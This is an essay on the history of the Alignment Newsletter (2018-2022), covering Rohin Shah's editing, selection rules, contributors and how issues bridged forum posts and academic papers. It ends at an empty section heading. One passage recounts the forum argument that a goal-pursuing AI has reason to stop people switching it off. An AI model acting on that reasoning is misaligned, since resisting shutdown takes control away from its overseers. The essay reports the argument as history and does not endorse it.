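# The Alignment Newsletter (2018–2022) as a link between online forums and academic research on AI alignment

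## The newsletter and the two bodies of work it connected

The Alignment Newsletter was an email publication about AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems try to do what their designers or users intend. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, sent the first public issue in April 2018 and the last, the 173rd, in July 2022. Issues listed recent work on alignment, and Shah or a contributor summarized the pieces they had read, usually adding an opinion.

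The newsletter covered two bodies of alignment work from the start, and its reputation as a link between them rests on that coverage. One consisted of posts on discussion websites and personal blogs, where people who worried about advanced AI wrote for one another. The other consisted of papers that researchers put on arXiv, an open preprint server, and submitted to machine-learning conferences.

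### Posts and papers around 2018

The main discussion site was LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning that had long also covered the dangers of advanced AI. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Arnold, one of its developers, wrote that much of the site's value had come from technical research on alignment, and that holding those discussions publicly had let newcomers catch up and join in. But researchers also had needs that a semi-private forum would serve better. The most technical of them had been using a separate site, the Agent Foundations Forum, since about 2015. The LessWrong team replaced it with the Alignment Forum, which opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and officially on 29 October, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a sister site. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) described it as a hub for technical research that would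 also make it easier for new people to start.

The academic work was also recent. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in 2016, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Shah would later work, launched at Berkeley the same year. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" framed accident risks as practical machine-learning problems.

Posts and papers had different readers. At its launch, the Alignment Forum had between 50 and 100 members who could post directly. Most of them worked at organizations such as CHAI, the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that mostly did mathematical work on the theory of agents. Everyone else read and commented through LessWrong, where each Forum post also appeared. Anyone in machine learning could read a paper on arXiv, and most people in the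 field had no particular interest in alignment.

Review differed more sharply. On the Forum it consisted of comments and votes, and members could promote a good LessWrong post to the Forum. In a passage that the EA Forum reproduces, the founders wrote that twenty years earlier they might have built a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could do peer review faster and more comprehensively. Academics usually use the term differently. At a machine-learning conference, anonymous referees judge a paper and the organizers accept or reject it. ArXiv does no refereeing, so a preprint there has the form of an academic paper but may not have passed peer review.

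This arrangement left a gap that remained after the newsletter ended. Years later, in *An Alignment Journal*, Riedel and MacKinlay announced plans for a peer-reviewed journal and argued that forums and preprint servers are faster than established venues but lack their quality certification and institutional legitimacy. They wrote that conferences lack suitable reviewers for some alignment work and are unlikely to accept a paper that does not improve a score on an accepted benchmark. They were arguing for their own project, but their argument applies at least as well to 2018, when some authors probably posted on forums because they had nowhere else to send their work.

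The Forum's working rule on style was that researchers could post anything they would say to a colleague in the lab. Posts could be speculative, unfinished, or replies to other people's recent posts. A paper had to stand on its own and contain a result. Shah wrote up one piece of work for both audiences. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019), he followed a paper with a post on the Berkeley AI Research blog and another of the same name on the Alignment Forum. The Forum version went further into the details and background.

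The two sides also assumed different background knowledge. In forum posts that the newsletter covered in April 2018, writers asked whether an AI could safely learn corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to let people correct it), and whether it could do so through "iterated distillation and amplification". In this proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano, a person works with copies of a weak AI system, a new system learns to imitate the combination, and the cycle repeats. A machine-learning researcher would not have met either term in a textbook. Papers in the same issue required familiarity with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error, and were probably just as opaque to many LessWrong readers.

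Shah (2019) tried to stay accessible both to people in traditional AI and to people at MIRI, but he admitted in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* that he relied on jargon and intuitions he did not explain. He recommended Google Scholar for finding academic ideas and the newsletter's own database for finding the rest.

The researchers were less divided than the venues. When the Forum's developers asked 34 beta invitees to rate what they wanted to read from one to five, theoretical work like MIRI's or CHAI's averaged 4.4 and machine-learning work like OpenAI's or DeepMind's averaged 4.2. Attempts to explain or summarize earlier alignment research averaged 3.7. Researchers also moved between institutions. MIRI's *March 2018 Newsletter* announced that Andrew Critch, previously on leave from MIRI, had become CHAI's first research scientist and would continue to advise his old team.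 But the developers had picked the 34 invitees because they already worked on alignment or close to it. Their answers don't show what interested the much larger number of machine-learning researchers who had never opened LessWrong, and the more ambitious claims about the newsletter depend on those researchers.

### Shah, CHAI and the 173 issues

Shah came to alignment from program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. According to the biographical note on his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, he began his PhD in that field and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year. Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell advised his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, which argues that an AI system can learn something about what people want by observing surroundings they have already arranged to suit themselves.

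Shah was new to AI safety when he began summarizing it. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, Shah (2021) estimated that he had spent a year and a half in the field by shortly after April 2019, which means he entered it only about half a year before the first issue.

The newsletter grew out of a CHAI seminar at which someone suggested that the members take turns finding new papers for one another. Shah was already finding papers for himself and volunteered to do it for everyone. He sent five internal emails over just under two months before making the newsletter public. The first public issue, on 9 April 2018, went to Shah and one test recipient.

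Outside contributors joined the newsletter in autumn 2018. Richard Ngo volunteered in September, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards to cover robustness and uncertainty. The lead highlight of *Alignment Newsletter #28*, published on 15 October, is a summary by "Dan H" of a paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

In the summer of 2019 the newsletter slowed to one issue every two weeks, and in August Shah advertised for help. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported that by the end of September the newsletter had eight active summarizers, optional pay for everyone who helped, a formal application process and a new publisher, Georg Arndt. Weekly issues resumed. But Shah wrote that by April 2021 more than half of the contributors had stopped producing summaries and he was again writing most of the content.

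By January 2021 Shah had joined DeepMind's technical safety team, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021). He kept editing the newsletter, with a standing note that it gave his personal views and not his employer's, but issues came more slowly. On his *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, Shah released the audio of issue 171 on 23 January 2022, of issue 172 on 5 July, with an apology for the long hiatus, and of issue 173, the last issue, on 21 July. The careers organization 80,000 Hours later introduced him in an interview as head of AGI (artificial general intelligence) alignment and safety at Google DeepMind.

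About 120 to 130 of the 173 issues, or 70 to 75 per cent, date from Shah's time as a PhD student. Issue 145 went out on 9 April 2021, and counting back a week at a time puts issue 129 in mid-December 2020. That issue already carried the note about DeepMind, and Shah may have started there some weeks earlier. His time as a student matters for the question of a link because he was writing from inside a university laboratory. Shah thought that the mixture of comment on current AI and reasoning about the future showed mainstream researchers that he was not "some random outsider".

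### What an issue looked like and where it went

Issue 129 is typical of the later layout. It opens with highlights, the entries that Shah thought most technical alignment researchers would find useful. Technical alignment work follows, grouped under learning human intent, robustness, forecasting and miscellaneous. The issue ends with news of a postdoctoral job and an introductory seminar. Many issues also had a section for other progress in AI. Early issues had more headings and many more bare links. One from April 2018 has headings for agent foundations, interpretability, adversarial examples and AI strategy, among others, and lists many items without a summary.

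A full entry begins with the title, the authors and the summarizer's name. The summary comes next and includes only what the authors would agree with. An opinion follows the summary, under the name of whoever holds it.

The highlight of issue 129 shows why the separation was useful. It covers a paper by Zitong Yang and colleagues on the errors of neural networks. If researchers train a network many times on different samples of the same data, bias is how far the average of the resulting models is from the truth, and variance is how far the individual models scatter around that average. Classical theory predicts that larger models have lower bias and higher variance. Yang and colleagues found that in deep networks variance first rises with size and then falls.

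The summary, by a contributor who signed as Nicholas, covered only machine learning. Nicholas raised safety in the opinion that followed, noting that most of the extra error on unfamiliar data came from bias and that deeper networks had less of it. Larger models might therefore become more robust, which would make powerful AI systems safer. Shah then added a second opinion, with a guess at why variance rises and falls. A forum reader who had never heard of the paper got the statistical results and a reason to care about them, and could tell that only the results came from Yang and colleagues.

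A script generated each issue from a public spreadsheet of every entry. Shah suggested that people think of him as maintaining the spreadsheet and "incidentally" emailing out a weekly list of changes to it. In *Ai Newsletters* (2018), Rosie Campbell, a colleague of Shah's at CHAI, recommended the highlights for readers in a hurry.

Shah distributed the newsletter mainly by email, but also posted the issues to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and shared them on Twitter. The LessWrong index of the series (Shah, 2018, *Alignment Newsletter*) shows the Alignment Forum's symbol beside every issue except number 61, which was about AI policy. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, recorded an audio version. The podcast directory page for the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* lists 100 episodes, so if the list is complete, some seventy issues were never recorded. By April 2019 Xiaohu Zhu was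 translating the newsletter into Mandarin, and Shah hoped it would spread to AI researchers in China.

The cross-posts could only reach people who visited the forums. Academics who did not visit them would have had to find the newsletter by email, on Twitter, as a podcast or through a colleague.

### The claim in four parts

Shah's original aim was to save technical safety researchers time by telling them what to read, not to connect the forums with academia. After a year, the benefits Shah listed included teaching researchers about areas outside their own subfield and improving the reputation of AI safety among AI researchers in general. The idea of a two-way link between forums and academia goes further than either of these benefits. It combines four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

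One claim is that the newsletter brought academic papers to forum readers. The archive records every paper the newsletter presented to them, but readership figures and readers' own reports are needed to tell whether they read the summaries or would have found the papers anyway.

It is harder to show that the newsletter also brought forum ideas to academics. That would require evidence that people outside the alignment community subscribed, and some sign that they used what they read.

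The two sides may also have come to share terms, and the newsletter may have helped. Dates can show that a term appeared in an issue before it appeared in papers, but they cannot easily separate the newsletter's influence from that of people who moved between institutions, like Critch, or of the Alignment Forum, which opened the same year. Shared terms are also not always a good sign. The one possible harm that Shah thought important enough to discuss was an information cascade, in which a belief spreads because people copy one another without weighing the evidence. He was not too worried, because he doubted that a single idea could spread widely through so crowded a newsletter. He made an exception for big ideas that the newsletter often repeated, and the same concern could apply to terms it used regularly.

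Last, if the newsletter did something that nothing else did, its readers should have lost something when it stopped in July 2022. This is the closest thing to an experiment in its history, but it is a poor one, because the field was changing quickly and other people could start replacements.

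## How it was made: the editor's own account

Most of what outsiders know about how the newsletter was made comes from Shah. He publicly reviewed the project in April 2019 and again in April 2021, advertised for contributors in between, and described his editorial policy in issue 149, about a month after the second review. These accounts matter to the idea of a two-way link between forums and academic research because Shah's own reading habits and judgement largely decided which papers reached forum readers and which posts reached everyone else.

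### From a seminar to a public email

In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah explained that he was already summarizing papers for his own notes when he volunteered at the CHAI seminar. To save his colleagues more time, he decided to summarize each item briefly and say when it would be worth reading. By the fourth internal email he had realized he could not summarize everything he found, and he began sending some links without summaries.

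Three years later, Shah told the story differently in an interview with Robin Chauhan for TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning (*DeepMind Research Scientist Dr. Rohin Shah on Value Alignment*, recorded 22 March 2022). He recalled that his emails began as bare links. A couple of weeks later he added a sentence on each paper's topic and who might want to read it, and after a while he wrote longer summaries. Colleagues then told him that the emails were useful and that he should make them public, which he did after testing them for another three or four weeks.

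The two versions disagree about whether bare links or summaries came first. The 2019 version is probably right, because Shah wrote it about a year after the events and linked to the internal emails. The order hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason to prefer what Shah wrote at the time to what he remembered later.

Shah ran the private trial because he thought people's willingness to try new things was a limited resource, and that anyone who launched a poor project used some of it up. If a few alignment newsletters had already started and failed, he thought, people would have expected his to fail too and would not have subscribed. He therefore wanted the newsletter to be fairly good before he launched it. He also privately committed to publishing for at least six months, provided that other people still found the issues valuable. By April 2019 he had replaced this with a rolling three-month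 commitment. He admitted he could not point to any good outcome of committing himself this way. His one regret was that he had not first studied other newsletters, such as Import AI. He might then have seen the value of opinions and detailed summaries from the beginning.

The format kept changing after the launch. Shah guessed in the interview that it settled after ten to fifteen public issues, or between mid-June and mid-July 2018 according to the dates in Shah's index.

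### Finding and choosing the work

In April 2019 Shah listed his sources: other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website that helps people search and filter arXiv papers. Arxiv Sanity had been his main source of academic work, but it had almost stopped working for him and he did not know why. Twitter had become worse too, he suspected because it had learned to show him attention-grabbing and controversial posts even though he tried not to click on them. He asked readers for better methods, and said that if the trouble continued he might summarize academic papers that interested him whether or not they were recent.

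This difficulty was greater for papers than for posts. Anyone can see every new post on the Alignment Forum by scrolling through the site, but on arXiv, papers relevant to alignment appear among thousands of others on machine learning. Shah could therefore be fairly sure of seeing the Forum posts he might want to cover. For academic papers, he relied more on recommendation software and on what other people happened to mention.

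In a comment on the EA Forum's copy of *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah estimated that he needed about five minutes to decide whether an item belonged in the newsletter. Reading and summarizing the item took longer.

By 2021 the editor could describe his criteria for including an article. It had to present a new idea that the newsletter had not yet covered, with decent evidence that the idea was true, useful or worth considering. He would usually leave out a replication, for instance, unless he had doubted the original result. He also looked for a plausible way the new knowledge might help an alignment researcher. General machine-learning papers could pass this test because he thought a good picture of how AI develops should be very useful for alignment research.

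At first Shah tried to cover most of the good work in a few subfields, especially reward learning, in which an AI system learns what people want from their behaviour or feedback. As he learned more, he became excited about too many subfields to keep up with them all. He still tried to cover almost every good paper or post that was directly about alignment, but he chose among the rest by quick intuition, and much relevant work never got a summary. An academic paper that was useful for alignment but did not discuss it was therefore less likely to appear than a forum post written specifically about alignment.

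Shah did not highlight every important article. He gave the example of a paper on all the practical tricks needed to make learning from human feedback work. It could be very important, but he probably wouldn't highlight it, because many technical alignment researchers did not work with such systems and would not read it.

In 2019 Shah admitted that he often skipped good forum work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory that MIRI pursued, because he found it hard to understand. An academic who relied on the newsletter in its first year would have missed much of the forums' most distinctive work. Shah later made up for some of this. His index includes an issue on Cartesian frames, a formal way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment, and another on finite factored sets, a mathematical framework for reasoning about cause and time.

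### Summaries, opinions and the spreadsheet

Shah included only things in a summary that the authors would agree with, but he explained in 2021 that he usually left out claims he thought were wrong. If such a claim was central to the article, he included it and typically gave his disagreement in the opinion, unless he had already explained it in an earlier issue or explaining it would take too long.

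Shah often let authors comment on both the summary and the opinion. He reported that they were usually happy overall and had a few specific objections. This is some evidence that the summaries were fair to the authors. But an author may not mind when an editor drops a weak side claim, and a reader who relied on the summary would not learn that the authors had made it. The summaries probably made some papers look a little sounder than they were.

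Shah thought opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He argued that many papers and posts are written more to impress readers than to inform them. Even authors who care about the truth tend to be too positive about their ideas, because they write up the ones they think are important. A researcher who did not do the work can give less involved readers a better sense of how much it matters.

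By the same argument, his opinions on his own work were less valuable, and he saw no easy solution. In issue 149 he summarized a paper he had co-written on inferring people's preferences from the current state of their surroundings, and gave no opinion on it. Contributors could have the same conflict of interest. According to the podcast directory Chartable, Hendrycks summarized "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" for an episode released in October 2021, and he was the first of that paper's four authors.

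Each entry went into the spreadsheet. Shah had set up a private version before the first public issue, to replace a Google document where he tracked his reading. He built consistency checks into the script that generated the issues, so that it stopped with an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary, or if the name in the summarizer column was not on a short list. A blank in that column meant that Shah had written the summary.

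In *The Alignment Newsletter #3*, from April 2018, Shah (2018) summarized a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that compared AI alignment with incomplete contracts, which cannot specify what the parties should do in every situation. The entry doesn't name a summarizer because nobody else was writing summaries yet. When Ngo joined, Shah added the column for the summarizer's name and changed a few lines of code. Later he created a tag that inserted links to earlier entries, so he no longer had to copy them by hand.

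This system gave forum posts and conference papers the same kind of row, and the script printed both in the same format under headings that mostly described their subjects. Readers could see who had written a piece and what Shah thought of it, but the layout did not rank peer-reviewed work above other work.

### The rule against strong criticism

At the start, Shah decided that the newsletter would avoid strong critiques of particular pieces of research. One reason was that his criticisms were often too harsh or based on a misunderstanding. When he had a negative impression of a paper or research agenda, he was about 90 per cent confident that he would think better of it after talking to the authors. He expected the same of any summarizer, because authors know more about why their approach might work than they put in the paper.

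He also worried about the newsletter's influence. It probably shaped the views of many people who thought about AI safety, so an unfair attack in it could start an information cascade. To reduce that risk, he wanted to include views he disagreed with and summarize them as well as he could. Separately, he did not want to alienate people, even with accurate criticism.

The 90 per cent figure is a prediction, not a count of past cases. It is also hard to interpret, because people often think better of a project after a friendly conversation with the person behind it, whether or not the project deserves it. It is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but it does not show that nine in ten of Shah's criticisms were mistaken. In 2021 he repeated the point without a number, writing that when a paper left him unenthusiastic, his opinion of it almost always rose after he talked to its authors.

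Shah acknowledged that the rule had drawbacks. Because he was not saying everything he believed, he was more likely to say false things by accident or give readers a wrong impression, and he counted this as a real loss. He was less troubled that the rule limited disagreement, which is one of the main ways a field makes progress, because researchers could disagree elsewhere. He expressed his own stronger disagreements on the Alignment Forum, by email and in person. He suspected that the rule also reduced his readership, since arguments are more interesting than dry summaries, but he did not know whether this was bad.

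The script could produce both a public newsletter and a private one for CHAI from the same spreadsheet. Shah put any strong critiques only in the private one, so readers outside CHAI read a milder view of weak papers than he actually held.

The rule probably helped the newsletter's standing with academics. A machine-learning researcher who found a PhD student dismissing their paper in a public email would have had little reason to keep reading or to take alignment more seriously. But subscribers could not tell whether a lukewarm opinion was Shah's full view or whether he had cut harsher criticism. Shah also left out claims he thought were wrong, which made the public version even more generous. Forum readers who used the newsletter to judge academic work would have formed a somewhat more favorable view of it than Shah held.

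### From recommending papers to explaining them

When the newsletter began, Shah wrote summaries only to help researchers decide what to read. Within a year he was making some detailed enough that researchers would need the original only if they wanted to study it closely. For papers, he often aimed to write something more useful than the abstract, introduction and conclusion together. He did not know exactly why the summaries had grown.

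In 2021 he described the change as a move from "advertisements" to "explanations". An advertisement gives the problem and the results so that readers can decide whether to read the paper. An explanation also gives the insight that made the results possible, defines jargon and uses examples.

Shah's summary of a robotics paper by Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues, in issue 149, is a good example of his explanations. He asked readers to imagine a robot that passes a person on the right when we want it to pass on the left. If we can only change its path a little at a time, we will never succeed, because some path in between runs straight into the person. Cao, Kwon and colleagues argued that the same thing can happen when researchers fine-tune an AI system trained on one task for another. Fine-tuning changes the system in small steps, and some of those steps may lead through behaviour that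 scores very badly. They proposed training first in a simulation without the large penalty for that behaviour, then gradually bringing the penalty back.

The paper's title refers to "homotopy classes", a term from topology that would have put off many forum readers. They could follow Shah's summary without knowing the term, and they could also follow why he doubted that the problem would be as serious for larger networks. They would have learned from an advertisement only that fine-tuning sometimes fails and that the new method was faster.

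Some subjects got a whole issue. Shah's examples included Cartesian frames and "biological anchors", a method of forecasting when AI will transform the economy by comparing the computing power needed to train it with quantities from biology.

In 2019 Shah worried that he would not be able to keep up with the growing amount of writing, especially after the launch of the Alignment Forum. By 2021 the field was producing more, but he was summarizing fewer articles in each issue because his summaries were longer. He had also become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know, and he was choosing articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of the problem. He expected other researchers to choose quite different articles, especially academic ones.

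He told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work. He also warned that it was not as good an overview of the field as it had once been, though he still thought it pretty good. He believed his views had settled soon after the first retrospective. In 2021 he still agreed with what he had said about alignment in a conversation in August 2019, but he doubted that a similar conversation in August 2018 would have held up for even a year.

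The archive therefore begins as a newcomer's survey of the field and gradually becomes a specialist's selection. In the later years, forum readers could learn more from each academic paper, but they saw fewer papers, and Shah had chosen those to suit a particular view of alignment.

### Hours, contributors and pay

In April 2019 Shah estimated that each issue took him about 15 hours, and that Ngo and Hendrycks together added between two and five. Over the first year he had spent 700 to 800 hours. He would have spent many of those hours reading papers anyway, so he counted only 300 to 400 of them as additional time spent on the newsletter. That was still comparable to the time he had put into two of his research projects combined, including the papers, blog posts and talks.

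Shah probably calculated these totals from weekly estimates rather than logging his hours. He had published 52 issues by then, which at 15 hours each would take 780 hours. He estimated the extra time at four to five hours a week in the beginning and eight to ten by the end. If it rose steadily, the total would be between about 310 and 390 hours. Both results match his totals, but all the figures depend on how well he could estimate a typical week.

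The extra hours rose because Shah was getting less out of the reading. At first he wanted to read and summarize many papers for his own education, so the newsletter added little work. A year later he wanted to read fewer papers, and more of his reading was for the subscribers.

To share the work, Shah considered paying summarizers, letting anyone submit a summary while he wrote the opinions, or writing good guides for new contributors. In April 2019 he preferred to summarize a smaller share of what came out. When a commenter on the EA Forum suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, Shah replied that this would roughly double its length, and that he was pretty sure people already did not read all of it. He also thought a full-time researcher like himself would do more good by doing research than by summarizing everything.

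Four months later he changed his mind. Shah (2019), in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, reported a backlog of more than 100 articles that he would probably have wanted to send out. Other work now seemed more important to him. He also wanted help because, having developed beliefs of his own, he had become worse at reading posts from the author's perspective. He thought he would now do worse on an "Ideological Turing Test", in which a person tries to state an opponent's position well enough to pass as someone who holds it. He hoped more writers would bring a greater diversity of opinions.

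Applicants had to write a trial summary and opinion, which Shah expected to take one to four hours. He suggested six articles, two forum posts and four papers. He wanted people who would write at least 20 summaries over time, four of them in the first month so that he could train the new writers. An expert in a subject the newsletter rarely covered, such as formal verification, could instead agree to summarize the relevant papers for six months. Applicants needed some knowledge of their chosen topic but only basic familiarity with arguments about AI safety, so a machine-learning researcher who was new to alignment could have qualified.

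Shah had no means of paying anyone when he posted the call. He thought he could get a grant, but the paperwork and taxes might cancel out the time he saved. He had solved this just over five weeks later, when CHAI announced the optional pay. Shah also wanted to hand over the production work, which took him about half an hour per issue and included sending the text out for proofreading, correcting it and updating the database. By 2021, Georg Arndt of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups, shared the publishing and organization.

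The call brought in six new summarizers. Although most contributors had stopped writing by April 2021, Shah considered the recruitment a success. He was spending less time on the newsletter, training people had been easier than he expected, and most of the recruits had written a fair number of good summaries before they stopped. He had known he would need to keep recruiting, but he decided not to because he had come to prefer a newsletter about his own views.

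That may be how it happened, but cause and effect could also be reversed. Shah had recruited contributors partly to broaden the range of opinion, and without them the newsletter was bound to reflect his views, whether or not he chose that. Either way, the attempt to make it less dependent on him worked for a while and then lapsed.

### Checking the account

Shah's account of his own decisions is reliable, and it matches the archive where the two overlap, for instance on when Hendrycks joined. His memory for older details was mixed. In the 2022 interview he thought, but wasn't certain, that he had summarized Stuart Russell's book in issue 69, and the index confirms this. But in April 2021 he was puzzled to find that he had reached only issue 145, when three years of weekly issues should have brought him to about 157. He had completely forgotten that the newsletter came out every two weeks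 in the summer of 2019, and found the explanation in his own call for contributors.

Outsiders cannot check how much criticism he removed from the public version, because the CHAI version was internal. His explanations of his early choices are also less reliable than his descriptions of them. In 2019 he wrote that he was sure he was rationalizing some of those choices with hindsight. He knew of very few mistakes, but he attributed this mainly to a lack of feedback.

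His statements about the newsletter's effects are the weakest part of his account. In the 2019 retrospective he wrote that he had tried and failed to work out whether its benefits outweighed its downsides. His best guess was that they did, mostly because people in the field thanked him. By August, when he was trying to recruit contributors, he was telling them simply that the work was "impactful" and referring them to the retrospective for details. In 2021 he wrote that he was as uncertain about the impact as he had been two years earlier.

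In the TalkRL interview, Shah also did not mention the newsletter when asked how alignment researchers, who did so much of their work on blogs and forums, could draw more attention from academics. The question came from Nathan Lambert, a PhD student at Berkeley who worked on robot learning, and Chauhan passed it on a few minutes after he and Shah had been discussing the newsletter. Shah answered that forums let researchers discuss ideas within days, but that non-experts find it hard to separate the good posts from the noise. He said that some researchers then turn the ideas into rigorous papers with experiments, and that those papers are what convince academics. His example was a forthcoming DeepMind project on the risk that a trained system will not robustly pursue the objective its designers chose. An unprepared answer to a broader question is weak evidence, but it suggests that Shah did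 not see the newsletter as the main way for forum ideas to reach academics.

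## What it carried in each direction: reading the archive

The issues are the best evidence of what the newsletter sent, because they don't depend on Shah's memory or opinion of the project. They don't record what readers took from it. Every subscriber received the same email, so a summary of a forum post went to any academics on the list and to forum regulars who had already read the post.

### Counting the entries

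*Alignment Newsletter #13* (Shah, 2018), an early issue, shows the mixture. It led with an OpenAI announcement about a video game and a forum post about Paul Christiano's research agenda. Further down, it listed essays on the theory of agents and papers on imitation learning. The table compares this issue with five later ones: 69, 94, 149 (which contained Shah's editorial policy), 162, and 173 (the last).

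Each work counts once, under the place where it first appeared. Papers include anything on arXiv or at a conference, wherever its authors worked. An article that explains a paper counts as the paper. Job notices, calls for applications and Shah's editorial notes do not count. The figures for issue 13 cover only the part from the top of the issue to the first entry on preventing bad behaviour, and those for issues 69 and 173 cover only the lead entry.

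| Issue | Entries counted | Papers | Forum or blog posts | Laboratory posts | Books | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (2018) | First 13 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 69 (2019) | Lead entry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 94 (2020) | All 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 149 (2021) | All 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 162 (2021) | All 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 173 (2022) | Lead entry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Issues 13, 94, 149 and 162 account for 33 works, of which 18 were posts and 13 were papers. All four issues had both, so Shah was putting the two kinds of work in front of the same readers in 2018, 2020 and 2021. The proportions are rough because the sample is small. It also isn't random, since issues 94 and 149 contain the two entries examined below and issue 162 has news of an app that reused the archive. The later parts of an issue tended to hold more general machine learning, so the figures for issue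 13 probably understate the number of papers in it.

The rows for 2019 and 2022 show even less. Shah titled issue 69 after Stuart Russell's new book and opened issue 173 with a paper on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. We can't infer the balance in those years from either fact.

The count also doesn't show how differently Shah treated posts and papers at first. In the first 13 entries of issue 13, he summarized five of the seven posts but only one of the five papers. He listed the other four by title, with links, so a forum reader would have learned only that papers such as "Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for General-sum Stochastic Games" existed. In issues 94, 149 and 162, every paper had a summary.

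Shah and his contributors still gave their own views on posts more often than on papers. In those three later issues, nine of the 11 posts had a separate opinion, compared with four of the eight papers. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance. Shah considered these opinions the newsletter's key feature, so if the difference is real, forum readers got less of that feature on academic work, where they probably needed it most.

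Issue 162 has only one paper, but Shah's entry on it takes up more than a third of the issue. The paper is a report of more than 150 pages by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues on "foundation models", which are large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. Shah summarized part of the introduction and then picked out passages by page number. He noted, for example, that the robotics chapter emphasized many of the things alignment researchers worked on, including robustness and how to specify a task. He pointed readers to the report's review of AI safety but suspected that it would contain little new for them.

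The papers came from a fairly narrow part of machine learning. Seven of the 13 were about systems that learn by imitation or infer a goal from behaviour, a subject close to Shah's doctoral research. A forum reader who relied on these issues would have learned a good deal about imitation learning but little about the rest of the field.

### Work that had already crossed over

Some entries don't fit neatly into either direction. "Openness Norms in AGI Development", in issue 94, was a forum post by Sublation about two papers on why scientists share their results. In one of the papers' models, research groups race towards a discovery and the first to reach it gets all the credit. Sharing information makes the discovery come sooner without changing each group's chance of winning, so sharing everything is better than sharing nothing. But if sharing helps some groups more than others, a group whose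 chances would fall has a reason to keep its work secret, and the others then do the same.

Sublation applied this to AI companies. Safety research probably doesn't affect who wins the race, so companies have a reason to share it while keeping their capabilities work secret. In the other model, scientists get credit for each stage of a project they are first to publish, and they publish whenever they can because the early stages earn a lot of credit for little effort. That model seemed less relevant to AI, where most of the profit comes at the end. The table lists this entry as a forum post, although most of its content came from academic papers. Sublation had already brought those papers to the forum, and the newsletter spread the resulting post.

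In issue 13, Shah himself connected engineering results to forum theory. OpenAI had announced OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that had begun to beat amateur players at the video game Dota 2. Shah was surprised that a scaled-up version of an existing training method could handle long-term planning. He also noted that a version of the code with a serious bug had still produced a system that beat humans, which he called "Not encouraging for safety".

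Shah used the same bug again several entries later, when he disagreed with a forum writer, zhukeepa. Zhukeepa had argued that an AI that modifies itself needs something close to a mathematical proof that each change is good, because cautious reasoning might miss a disastrous one. Shah expected most bad changes to make a system perform worse, in which case it could notice and undo them. He gave OpenAI Five as a public example of software that did well despite serious bugs.

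This is a better example of a link than two summaries side by side, because Shah used evidence from one kind of work to test an argument from the other. But the evidence was thin, because a bug in the training code for a game is very different from an AI that redesigns itself. Shah also acknowledged that hostile processes inside a system might exploit such bugs.

### A forum post for academics

The highlight of issue 94 was "Alignment as Translation", a forum post by John Wentworth. Shah's summary began with Wentworth's premise that powerful AI systems can be thought of as approaching omniscience. Forum writers often reason from an extreme case like this, whereas a machine-learning paper normally starts from an existing system. Wentworth argued that if an AI knows almost everything, what still limits the technology is the interface, meaning whatever lets people specify what the AI should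 do.

Shah then explained why Wentworth thought a good interface would be hard to build. People think in abstractions such as objects and intentions, but an AI may organize its knowledge differently, for instance as a low-level simulation of the world. Someone has to translate between the two without losing the meaning, and Wentworth considered this the central problem of alignment. He discussed several approaches, but each only reduced the amount of translation and still needed an initial one.

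A computer scientist could follow all of this, since "interface" and "abstraction" are ordinary words in the field. Shah made three forum assumptions explicit: that very capable AI is the right case to study, that such an AI would lack a correct specification more than it lacked ability, and that its concepts might be alien to us. Readers who disagreed could therefore see which assumption they rejected. But Shah did not describe the approaches Wentworth had considered, so an academic who wanted to work on the problem would have had to read the post.

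Shah's opinion was harder for an outsider to follow, because he explained his own assumptions less well than Wentworth's. He liked the view but wasn't sure that translation was the central problem. He thought it important that the AI is optimizing something, because this rules out remedies such as an undo button or an off switch, which he would otherwise have preferred. He did not explain why it rules them out. The usual argument on the forums is that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not reach the goal once it was off. Forum regulars knew this argument, but other readers would have had to follow the link to a longer discussion.

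Shah also did not connect the post with any academic work on the same problem, though he did so for another forum post in the issue, by Jesse Clifton. Clifton imagined two parties with different goals, each of which builds a learning agent to act for it. Even if the parties agreed in advance on a fair measure of their joint welfare and let the agents punish departures from it, the agents could start with different prior beliefs or choose strategies that belong to different Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Either mismatch could end very badly for both sides.

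Shah compared this with a paper he had co-written. He preferred the paper's framing, in which the best action depends heavily on who your partner is, and you may not know. A machine-learning researcher who found Clifton's ideal strategists too abstract could have started with that framing. Shah could make the connection because he had worked on the paper, and he could not have done the same for every forum post.

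### A robotics paper for forum readers

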